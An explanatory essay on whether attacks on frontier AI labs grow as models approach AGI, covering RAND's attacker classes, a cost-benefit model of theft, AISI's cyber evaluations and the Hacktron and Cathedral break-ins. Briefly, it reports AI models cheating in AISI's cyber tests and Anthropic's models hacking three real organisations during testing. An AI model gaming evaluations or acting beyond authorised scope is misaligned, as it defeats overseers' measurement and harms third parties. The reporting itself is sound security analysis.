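# Do Security Threats to AI Labs Grow as AI Approaches Human-Level Generality?

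## What the claim says and what labs must protect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its goal is to build AGI safely. It competes with a handful of other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. These labs hold things that criminals, rival companies and foreign governments want, and many people who work on the labs' security expect pressure from such adversaries to grow as the models improve. OpenAI wrote in its blog post *Security on the Path to AGI* (26 March 2025) that it expects its adversaries to become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent" as it gets closer to AGI.

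The sentence introduces a list of defences, and OpenAI gave no figures to support it. Most of the post is announcements. The company raised its top reward for outsiders who report serious flaws in its systems from $20,000 to $100,000. It widened a grant programme that had funded 28 research projects in two years, out of more than a thousand applications. It had hired SpecterOps, a security firm, to run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, and it was using its own AI agents to help detect intruders. For Stargate, its data-centre project, it promised physical safeguards that would keep pace with the models inside. The only attack on itself that OpenAI mentioned was a recent spear-phishing campaign, which used deceptive messages aimed at particular employees. The claim is a forecast, and OpenAI was advertising security jobs in the same post, so it had some reason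 to make the threat sound large. But it also sees the attacks on its own systems better than any outsider can.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Numerous" refers to the number of attackers. "Tenacious" and "persistent" mean nearly the same thing, and describe an attacker who comes back after a failure or stays for years. OpenAI only implied in its 2025 post that attackers will also be better equipped, when it wrote of sophisticated attacks and changing tactics. Its staff made that claim explicit in 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they described a future in which companies face constant, sophisticated attacks by people using powerful open-source models that no frontier lab can contain.

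The number of attackers, their persistence and their equipment can change independently. Cheap tools might bring in thousands of amateurs who give up after a day, which would raise the number of attackers but lower their average persistence. A single intelligence service that decides it must have a lab's next model adds only one attacker but makes the lab's position far worse. A rise in the number of distinct groups would be evidence of more attackers. The same group returning after the lab has blocked it would be evidence of persistence, and the people, money and technique behind each operation would show how well equipped the attackers are.

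Attempts, successes and harm also need separate evidence. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, asked experts to rate the odds that a single operation would succeed by various routes to a model. It warned that the odds of at least one success are higher when many operations are likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, one attempt gives a 5% chance and twenty give about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. A lab that catches one intruder repairs the hole, which lowers the odds for the next, while an intruder who has learned from a failure raises them. Still, this is why a lab can be in more danger as the number of attackers grows, even if none of them gets any better.

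A successful attack need not do harm. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the model, even if the attacker never reached it. Reuters reported an example in November 2026, in a story that NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI said that in July they had broken into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI thanked them and took steps against similar attacks. The intruders succeeded, but no one has reported any harm to OpenAI beyond embarrassment.

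The public record also contains few attempts by the most capable attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the scarcity of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### What a lab holds that others want

The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research. They still need the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They also need computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750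 words). They can then adapt the model and use it without the lab's monitoring or restrictions, and the lab cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic insights are the know-how that makes AI systems better, such as training methods, designs, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running a model cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, reports that among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to use, while stolen insights give him a method that works on every model he trains afterwards. The 2026 report's example is reinforcement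 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this technique before publication could have made all their later language models much more usable.

However, an insight such as a training recipe is of little direct use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to follow it, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. This limits those who would steal insights for their own use to companies and states that already build large models. Weights appeal to more thieves because using them requires no further research.

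Insights are also harder to protect than weights. Weights are a very large file (RAND assumed terabytes for frontier models), which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. A lab can keep that file on a few servers, and most people who use the model never need to read it. Insights are spread across code, design documents, chat channels, slides and people's memories, and many employees need them to do their jobs. Outsiders can infer some of them from a product's behaviour. An important insight can also be small. Participants in a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The twenty experts whom RAND consulted considered human sources the leading danger, including employees who let something slip in a casual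 conversation or a conference talk. They also rated several routes to insights as feasible even for the weakest attackers, because those routes rely on mistakes by the defender.

According to the Reuters story, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The size of the code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared one contains neither model weights nor all of its code.

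Stealing an unreleased model's weights would give a thief abilities that nobody outside the lab has yet, perhaps before the lab has finished adding safeguards. Unreleased models are also kept in environments that labs build for speed. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of the test environments where researchers try out new models. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

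User data has a different kind of value, because people tell chatbots things that are useful for fraud, blackmail or spying on an employer. OpenAI had more than 400 million weekly users in March 2025. New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* describes flaws, found by independent researchers, that exposed employees' internal messages and would have given access to the company's code and users' chat logs. User data becomes more attractive to attackers as the number of users grows and as they confide more. It would still attract them if AI progress stopped, so attacks on user data are weak evidence about whether AGI draws attackers.

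Computing power is the hardest of these assets to carry away. An intruder has to use it in place, and can do so only as long as nobody notices the load. This lets the intruder train or run models at someone else's expense, which matters most to someone who already has stolen weights or a stolen recipe but lacks the machines to use them.

### How the argument developed

Worry about lab security predates OpenAI's forecast, and much of it came from inside the company. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about his fear that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI.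 He later said, in Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, that he had called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" and that OpenAI had told him worrying about Chinese espionage was "racist" and "unconstructive". OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked confidential information. A spokesperson said the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

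In 2023 RAND published an interim report on the theft of model weights, and in 2024 it published the full report. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them security or other senior staff at frontier AI companies, and recommended investing in security at once in case AI systems became much more capable within a few years. Aschenbrenner made the case far more starkly in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, released on 4 June 2024. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that labs would face the full force of foreign espionage once governments saw that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would decide military competition. He wrote that labs at that time could barely hold off amateurs. He granted that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, but he was concerned about the weights of a later AGI and the algorithmic secrets that labs were already developing.

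Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a deeper complaint, that describing AI as a contest between nations is itself a political act that makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. This is partly right, since a government that reads that superintelligence will be decisive has a new reason to spy. But if the complaint is right, attacks on labs will still grow. The disagreement is over why they will grow and whether it is wise to say so in public.

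The objection about dates matters less to OpenAI's sentence than to Aschenbrenner's essay. Less than ten months after the essay, OpenAI made a milder version of the same forecast, naming neither a year nor a country. The post also didn't define AGI, and labs define the term differently. But the claim needs only that capability keeps rising, because a better model is worth more to whoever steals it. One can check whether attacks grow from one generation of models to the next without settling which of them counts as AGI. The date does matter to a lab deciding how soon to spend money on protection.

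### Five classes of attacker

Saying that attackers are becoming better equipped requires a scale. RAND's 2024 report sorted operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a rough ceiling on the people, time and money for a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused this scale unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
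| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less money but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
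| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

RAND numbers its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match its categories of attack operations, so SL3, for instance, can likely stop an OC3 operation.

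The classes mark points on a continuum, and their budgets can be misleading. A state that has already built its tools and access can reuse them many times, so each further operation costs it much less than developing them did. RAND put both a criminal gang and a senior researcher who steals in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

The classes describe operations, and one attacker can run several kinds. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The threat to a lab can therefore jump if just one government starts treating it as an OC5 target instead of an OC4 target, even if no new attacker appears and hacking doesn't advance.

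## Why a more capable system attracts more attackers

A better model can draw more attackers even if hacking gets no easier and nobody new learns how to do it. An attacker compares what a theft might bring with what it will cost, and goes ahead when

p × V > c + d

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is what the prize is worth to the attacker, c is the cost of the operation, and d is the expected penalty (the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it). The number of attackers a lab faces is the number of actors for whom the inequality holds.

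All four quantities differ from one attacker to the next. When RAND (2024) announced its report on model weights, it gave the example that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software used to build and run a model, while the best-resourced state would have a more than 80% chance. These figures bear on p, but they cover only one route to a model, and the chance of stealing a model unnoticed may be much lower. V also need not be money, since a hacker who thinks all AI should be free might steal a model just to publish it.

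### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the inequality behaves. Three actors are considering an attack on the same lab.

| Attacker | p | V | c | d | p × V | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1% | $10 million | $280,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Competitor firm | 2% | $200 million | $1 million | $9 million | $4 million | $10 million |
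| State service | 5% | $2 billion | $10 million | 0 | $100 million | $10 million |

Only the state attacks. The criminals would spend three times what they could expect to gain. The competitor could afford the attack, but it could lose its business to lawsuits and prosecution, so its expected penalty is nine times the cost of the attack.

If the lab then trains a better model, worth five times as much to each of them, the expected gains rise to $500,000, $20 million and $500 million, and all three attack, though none has become more skilled. The competitor joins once the model is worth more than two and a half times the original value, and the criminals join at three times, so attackers join one by one as the value rises.

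Suppose the lab improves its defences until each attacker has a tenth of its former chance of success. The expected gains fall to $50,000, $2 million and $50 million, and only the state's is still above its costs. Better defences deter the weaker attackers first, because their expected gains were never far above their costs. To deter the state as well, the lab would have to cut the state's chance of success from the original 5% to below 0.1%. Real defences don't reduce every attacker's chances equally. A measure that stops a gang completely may barely slow an intelligence service, which makes the state even harder to deter.

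The same arithmetic explains some of the persistence OpenAI expects. The money spent on a failed attempt is gone, so the attacker applies the inequality only to the next attempt. If the failure has not lowered p or raised c by much, trying again is still worthwhile.

Setting the state's penalty at zero is a simplification. Dave Banerjee, in a forum post he calls hastily written, points out that a state would face diplomatic consequences if the world learned it had stolen an American company's model. He adds that the company could detect the theft, for instance by training the model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. But this works only if outsiders can use the stolen copy. A state that keeps the copy to itself avoids most of the penalty but gives up any publicly visible use of the model.

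### What raises the value of the prize

The commercial value of models is the most visible part of V and the easiest to overstate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to states. A December 2026 Financial Times story, relayed by the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by August 2026.

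However, a thief who steals the model cannot capture that revenue. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia would make no money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the model was still unreleased, the lab could release it and undercut the thief. A rival company that stole the weights would gain roughly what it saved on training, and training costs have risen with each generation of models.

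Military and cyber uses also add to V, and their contribution depends less on markets. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the agencies expected such abilities to become broadly available within the year, despite the labs' efforts to restrict them. Until that happens, the restrictions make theft more attractive. Someone who can rent a model for a few dollars has little reason to steal it, unless they want it without safeguards or monitoring. If the lab denies them access to the model's most dangerous abilities, stealing the weights is one of the few ways to get those abilities.

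Help with AI research could be the fastest-growing part of V. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally and that makes its AI research five times faster. A country that stole it might do a year's worth of its own AI research in about ten weeks, then use the better models it built to speed up its research again. The country would still need computing power for experiments, and Banerjee grants that a stolen model that does not speed up research may be worth much less. He also notes that if a model was trained on the lab's internal documents, whoever holds the weights could extract trade secrets by asking it the right questions. The research speedup is the strongest reason to expect attacks to increase specifically as AI approaches AGI, since a system that can do most intellectual work can presumably do most AI research.

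### Discoveries a lab has not published

A capable model can also make discoveries that a thief may want more than the model itself. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a joint statement with two other US cyber security offices on 2 December 2026. The three offices said that AI companies had recently reported findings that make some of today's cryptography less secure. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it, and protects bank transfers, diplomatic cables and most private messages.

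The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately called the threat significant and urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current codes. The messages are compatible because replacing encryption across a government takes a long time and has to start well before anyone can break it. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* adds that the agencies expect such AI capabilities to spread to criminals and to adversaries of the United States.

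Nobody has said publicly what the weaknesses are or which companies found them. A US official said they were not the theoretical findings Anthropic had published earlier that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal story. So at least one AI company knew of a flaw in encryption that people still rely on, and had information about it on its own computers before telling the government. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* concludes that code-breaking methods discovered by labs could be stolen. Neither that article nor the official statements report that anyone has stolen one.

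A secret like this is worth a great deal to an intelligence service. Spy agencies already collect encrypted messages that they cannot read, in the hope of decrypting them later. A new method of attack becomes less useful against new messages as organisations upgrade their systems, but it still works on messages already copied. A thief can also use the method without running the model that discovered it, although the code-breaking itself may take a lot of computing power. A lab's value as a target therefore depends on what its models have discovered as well as on how good they are. Outsiders cannot observe the discoveries, so an attacker may break in to find out whether there is anything worth taking.

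### Stolen weights go stale

So far V has only gone up, but a stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a stolen insight's shelf life as the time it stays more valuable than what everyone else has. That time ends when something better replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently, and they write that some innovations keep their advantage for only weeks.

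Stolen weights also lose value over time. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), values them at the cost of training an equally good model, and cites an estimate that this cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, matching a model that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, would cost about $20 million a year later and about $5 million a year after that. RAND's fourth class of attacker, the routine operations of leading intelligence services, may spend up to a year on a single operation, so a model that was the best available when the operation began may be a year old by the time its weights are stolen.

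This weakens the case for stealing any one model, but not for attacking the lab. The lab keeps building new models, and the next is usually worth more than the last. An attacker who understands this will seek lasting access to the lab's systems, so that it can take whichever model is newest. Each model's falling value therefore gives attackers a reason to be persistent, as OpenAI predicted. Some uses also do not require the best model. A model that is good enough to help someone build a weapon will still be good enough after better ones appear.

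### A thief still has to run the model

Weights are useless without computers to run them on. Ord considers a future in which the computing power used to train frontier models stops growing at about GPT-4's level, while the computing power used each time someone runs a model grows a hundredfold. In that case the weights would not become more valuable, and a thief who used the model as widely as companies use today's leading models would pay far more to run it than it had cost to train. This is a serious objection, because recent models do improve partly by using more computation on each answer. But the computing power used for training has kept growing so far, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier models.

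How much the running cost matters also depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, noted in its report on open models that the computing power a user saves by not training a model depends on how much they then run it. A company that wants to serve millions of customers would run a stolen model constantly. An intelligence service that wants to search a few hundred programs for flaws, or analyse one ministry's files, would run it much less. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens costs less than $5,000. Even if a newer model costs a hundred times more to run, the bill stays below $500,000, far less than the $10 million that the state in the example spends on the theft.

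The need for computing power therefore affects who attacks more than whether anyone does. It lowers V for criminals, who would have to rent or steal the machines, and for commercial rivals that want to sell to the public, but it lowers V very little for a state. For weights, this counts against the "numerous" part of OpenAI's forecast, because the extra attackers that a more valuable model should attract are those with the least use for a very large file.

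### Open models are only months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The NTIA recommends judging the risk from such models by how much they add to what people can already get elsewhere. The same test applies to theft, so a stolen model is worth only as much as its advantage over the best one the thief could download for free.

That advantage is currently small. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best open models could already do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Rivals can also narrow the gap without breaking in, by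 distillation. In September 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies accused China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

If L is the lead in months and m is what a month's lead is worth to the attacker, then V is roughly m × L. Four months is a short lead. As long as L stays the same, V can rise only if m does, so better models attract more attackers only if being a few months ahead comes to matter more. People who expect attacks on labs to grow sharply and people who expect AI to become an ordinary commodity disagree about whether it will. If many developers offer models that are good enough for most purposes, a month's lead may become less valuable even as the models improve.

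There are two reasons to think that the advantage is larger than four months. First, the four-month average understates the lag in the abilities that states care about most. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*. Second, general tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also held for Epoch AI's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. The analysis may overstate the gap, though, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting would make those models look worse than they are.

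The other reason is that Epoch AI compares models that the public can use. A thief who takes an unreleased model also gains the months before its release, plus any further time the lab restricts the model's strongest abilities. Banerjee doubts that released weights are worth much but makes an exception for unreleased ones. If a lab uses a model internally for half a year before releasing it, thieves could get a ten-month lead over open models, even though those models trail the lab's public products by only four months. The model might also be speeding up the lab's research during the months before release, when m is highest.

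### States that were already interested

The states best able to steal a model were probably interested before AGI. In the worked example, the state attacks from the start, and multiplying the value by five adds the criminals and the competitor but no second state. There are only a few leading cyber powers, so the number of them attacking cannot rise much.

The example treated c as fixed, but an attacker can increase its budget to improve its chance of success. When the prize is worth $2 billion, an extra $1 million is worth spending if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points. When the prize is worth $10 billion, the increase only has to exceed 0.01 points. The service can then justify better people, longer preparation and tools that it would otherwise have saved for another target. The lab would face the same adversary, but it would be better equipped and harder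 to remove. Less capable states, which have smaller budgets and no frontier labs of their own, may also find an attack worthwhile for the first time, although there is little public evidence on whether any have.

The record fits this account only loosely. If states stood to gain ten times what they spent, as in the example, we would expect them to have stolen a model by now. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The secrecy around state attacks, which RAND's experts described, may have hidden any thefts. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, hints at this secrecy. Two researchers who consult for the US government learned of an attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property, but they named neither the company nor the attacker. Another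 explanation is that V was lower than the example assumes, because good open models were available and distillation was cheaper than theft. Both explanations could be true, and the second gives some reason to doubt that attackers valued past models as highly as the labs did.

### What happened to vaccine developers in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic allows a check on the mechanism, because the value of research on the disease rose within weeks in early 2020. On 5 May 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that state-backed groups were targeting drug companies, universities and medical research organisations. The agencies said the pandemic had probably made such groups more interested in information about the disease, as the inequality would suggest. Eight days later the FBI and CISA warned that hackers affiliated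 with China were trying to obtain data on vaccines, treatments and tests.

The most detailed warning came on 16 July 2020, when the British centre and its Canadian and American counterparts published the advisory *APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development*. They wrote that APT29, a hacking group almost certainly part of Russian intelligence, had targeted vaccine developers in all three countries throughout 2020, very probably to steal research. Five days later, the US Department of Justice announced charges against two Chinese men whom it accused of hacking for more than ten years, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for China's Ministry of State Security. It said they had recently begun looking for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines, treatments and tests.

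None of these attackers was new. APT29 usually spied on governments, diplomats, think tanks and energy companies, and the two men had spent a decade hacking other victims. Vaccine developers faced more hackers because existing ones changed targets when vaccine research became more valuable. This supports the idea that an AI lab can quickly gain many new adversaries, and that they will already be experienced.

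The comparison with vaccine research is imperfect. Every government needed a vaccine at once and knew it, whereas the value of frontier AI rises over years and people disagree about how high it will go. If attackers respond to AI gradually, there may be no sudden increase like the one reported in spring 2020. Employees also moved to working from home that year, which made many organisations easier to attack, and security agencies watched medical research more closely, so they were bound to report more attacks on it. The advisories do not separate these causes from the rise in the value of vaccine research, and they cover attempts in much more detail than what the attackers obtained or whether it helped them.

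Stealing vaccine research is also more like stealing a training recipe than stealing a finished model's weights, because a country that stole a vaccine design still needed factories and clinical trials. And the leading intelligence services may have turned their attention to AI labs years ago. If so, the kind of sudden shift that vaccine developers saw has already happened, and any further increase would come from those services spending more.

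## How AI changes the cost of attack and defence

Better AI makes attacks cheaper, so a lab can gain attackers even if its models become no more valuable. Much of the cost of an attack is skilled work, such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, composing messages that fool employees, and reading through the stolen data. Malicious groups already use AI for parts of this work, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), and they can do real harm with models well below the frontier.

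### When an operation costs a tenth as much

In the decision model from the previous section, an attacker goes ahead when p × V is greater than c + d. Suppose AI cuts the operation cost, c, to a tenth for the three invented attackers and changes nothing else.

| Attacker | p | p × V | c + d before | c + d after | Break-even p before | Break-even p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $48,000 | 3% | 0.48% |
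| Competitor firm | 2% | $4 million | $10 million | $9.1 million | 5% | 4.55% |
| State service | 5% | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The criminals now attack. They would have joined once their operation cost less than $80,000, which takes only a 3.5-fold reduction. The competitor would stay out even if the operation were free, because its expected penalty of $9 million is more than twice its expected gain. Cheaper attacks therefore bring in people who are hard to prosecute, while a more valuable model also tempts firms that have something to lose. AI would change the competitor's decision only by making the competitor much harder to catch, which would lower d.

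The state was already attacking, and its profit on a single attempt barely changes. But $10 million now pays for ten attempts instead of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 5% to about 40%. Cheaper attacks can therefore make an attacker more persistent without changing its motives.

An attack no longer pays when its chance of success, p, is below (c + d) / V. After the fall in costs, the lab could still deter the criminals by cutting their chance of success from 1% to under 0.48%. So AI's effect on a lab's security depends on how quickly attacks become cheaper and how much AI helps the lab stop them.

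The model also treats p as fixed, but for beginners AI may change p more than c. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers with little or no technical knowledge had used its Claude models in extortion schemes against at least 17 companies. They demanded as much as $500,000, according to *Agentic AI Has Been Weaponized* (James, 2025). Without help, they would have had almost no chance of success however much they spent. None of the victims has been publicly named, and Anthropic could see only the abuse of its own product, so the case shows that beginners use AI in this way but not how often.

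### How fast the models are improving at hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the frontier models it tested succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024 (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). OpenAI saw a faster rise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025).

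A success rate stops being informative once it nears 100%, so AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) explains the method. AISI uses self-contained tasks that require the model to find and exploit a weakness. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. From a model's results across all the tasks, AISI estimates how long a task, in expert time, the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time.

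AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. The task length after t months is h₀ × 2^(t/T), where h₀ is today's task length and T is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated T at eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of progress gives about 45 minutes with the longer doubling time and about 94 minutes with the shorter one.

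Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than both trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration or a one-off jump because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The estimate for the period before Mythos is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software tasks, imply 4.2 months. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate.

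The institute also runs longer tests on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, so a model has to plan and keep going over a long sequence. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

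These runs used up to 100 million tokens each. At RAND's 2024 price per token, each run would cost under $500, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. A criminal syndicate could still afford a run at a hundred times that price.

### Undefended targets and real ones

The model starts inside a small simulated network, so it doesn't have to get past the outer defences, and no security team is there to notice its mistakes and shut it out. The tests are therefore better evidence about c, the labour an attack takes, than about p, the chance of success against a company that is watching for attacks. AISI wrote that its results cannot show how the models would fare against defended, real-world systems, and it is adding active defences to its future tests.

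Other errors can make scores too low or too high. The token limit makes models look weaker than they are, and AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. But in July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Some scores may therefore be too high, because a model that takes a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a break-in it did not carry out.

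There is less evidence from real targets, but it suggests that these skills also work outside simulations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the hacks. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge how good their defences were. Hostile users may have gone further. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that China-linked hackers used AI to attack Taiwan's government in the first cyberattack that ran autonomously from start to finish.

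### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

In 2026, two security firms used AI to get into both OpenAI and Anthropic, which should be harder targets than most. One of them, Hacktron AI, used Claude to reach OpenAI employees' accounts in July. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* gives the best account of how much Claude's help mattered. The three researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a flaw in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum, but they could not get the model to exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the researchers got in the next day.

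This is close to a controlled comparison, because the people, the target and the flaw stayed the same while the model changed. But the researchers had learned from the failed attempt, so the new model may not explain all of the improvement.

Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that the hack would have taken him two to three months alone and without Claude. The team took less than three days, at least twenty times faster. Three people working for three days is nine days of labour, though, which is about a seventh to a tenth of the 60 to 90 days he estimated, so the tenfold cut in the worked example looks reasonable. But the estimate is Pedhapati's own, and nobody has repeated the work without AI to check it. He thought he could do it in less than a day with newer models.

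The case provides less evidence about unskilled attackers. Pedhapati is a veteran who says his team has also hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams. Anthropic had authorised the researchers to use a version of Claude with looser restrictions on hacking, and Tom's Hardware reports that people carried out the rest of the attack by hand. In a post reproduced in CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack* (2026), Hacktron's founder wrote that AI reduces "the amount of scarce expertise needed", but he did not claim that it removes the need.

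The researchers were in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, so their expected penalty was close to zero. They proved their access by proposing a harmless change to OpenAI's private code, and say they stopped without studying or downloading it. OpenAI fixed the problem within about 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. It told CBS News that it had limited what the forum's sign-in credentials could access and revoked the affected ones.

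### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported in early October that it had used AI agents to break into Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days without success before the agents found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. According to a Reuters story on NDTV, Cathedral says the messages included channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

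AI agents took part in Cathedral's attack on Anthropic, though nobody has shown that Cathedral needed them. The attack succeeded in half a day after people had failed for several days, but Cathedral had changed its target as well as its method. Anthropic says that Cathedral's researchers spent those days attacking Anthropic's own software and only then turned to its suppliers' products, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed the Washington Post's story. The security researchers cited in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* saw no sophisticated AI attack, only a basic lapse in how Anthropic handled outside software.

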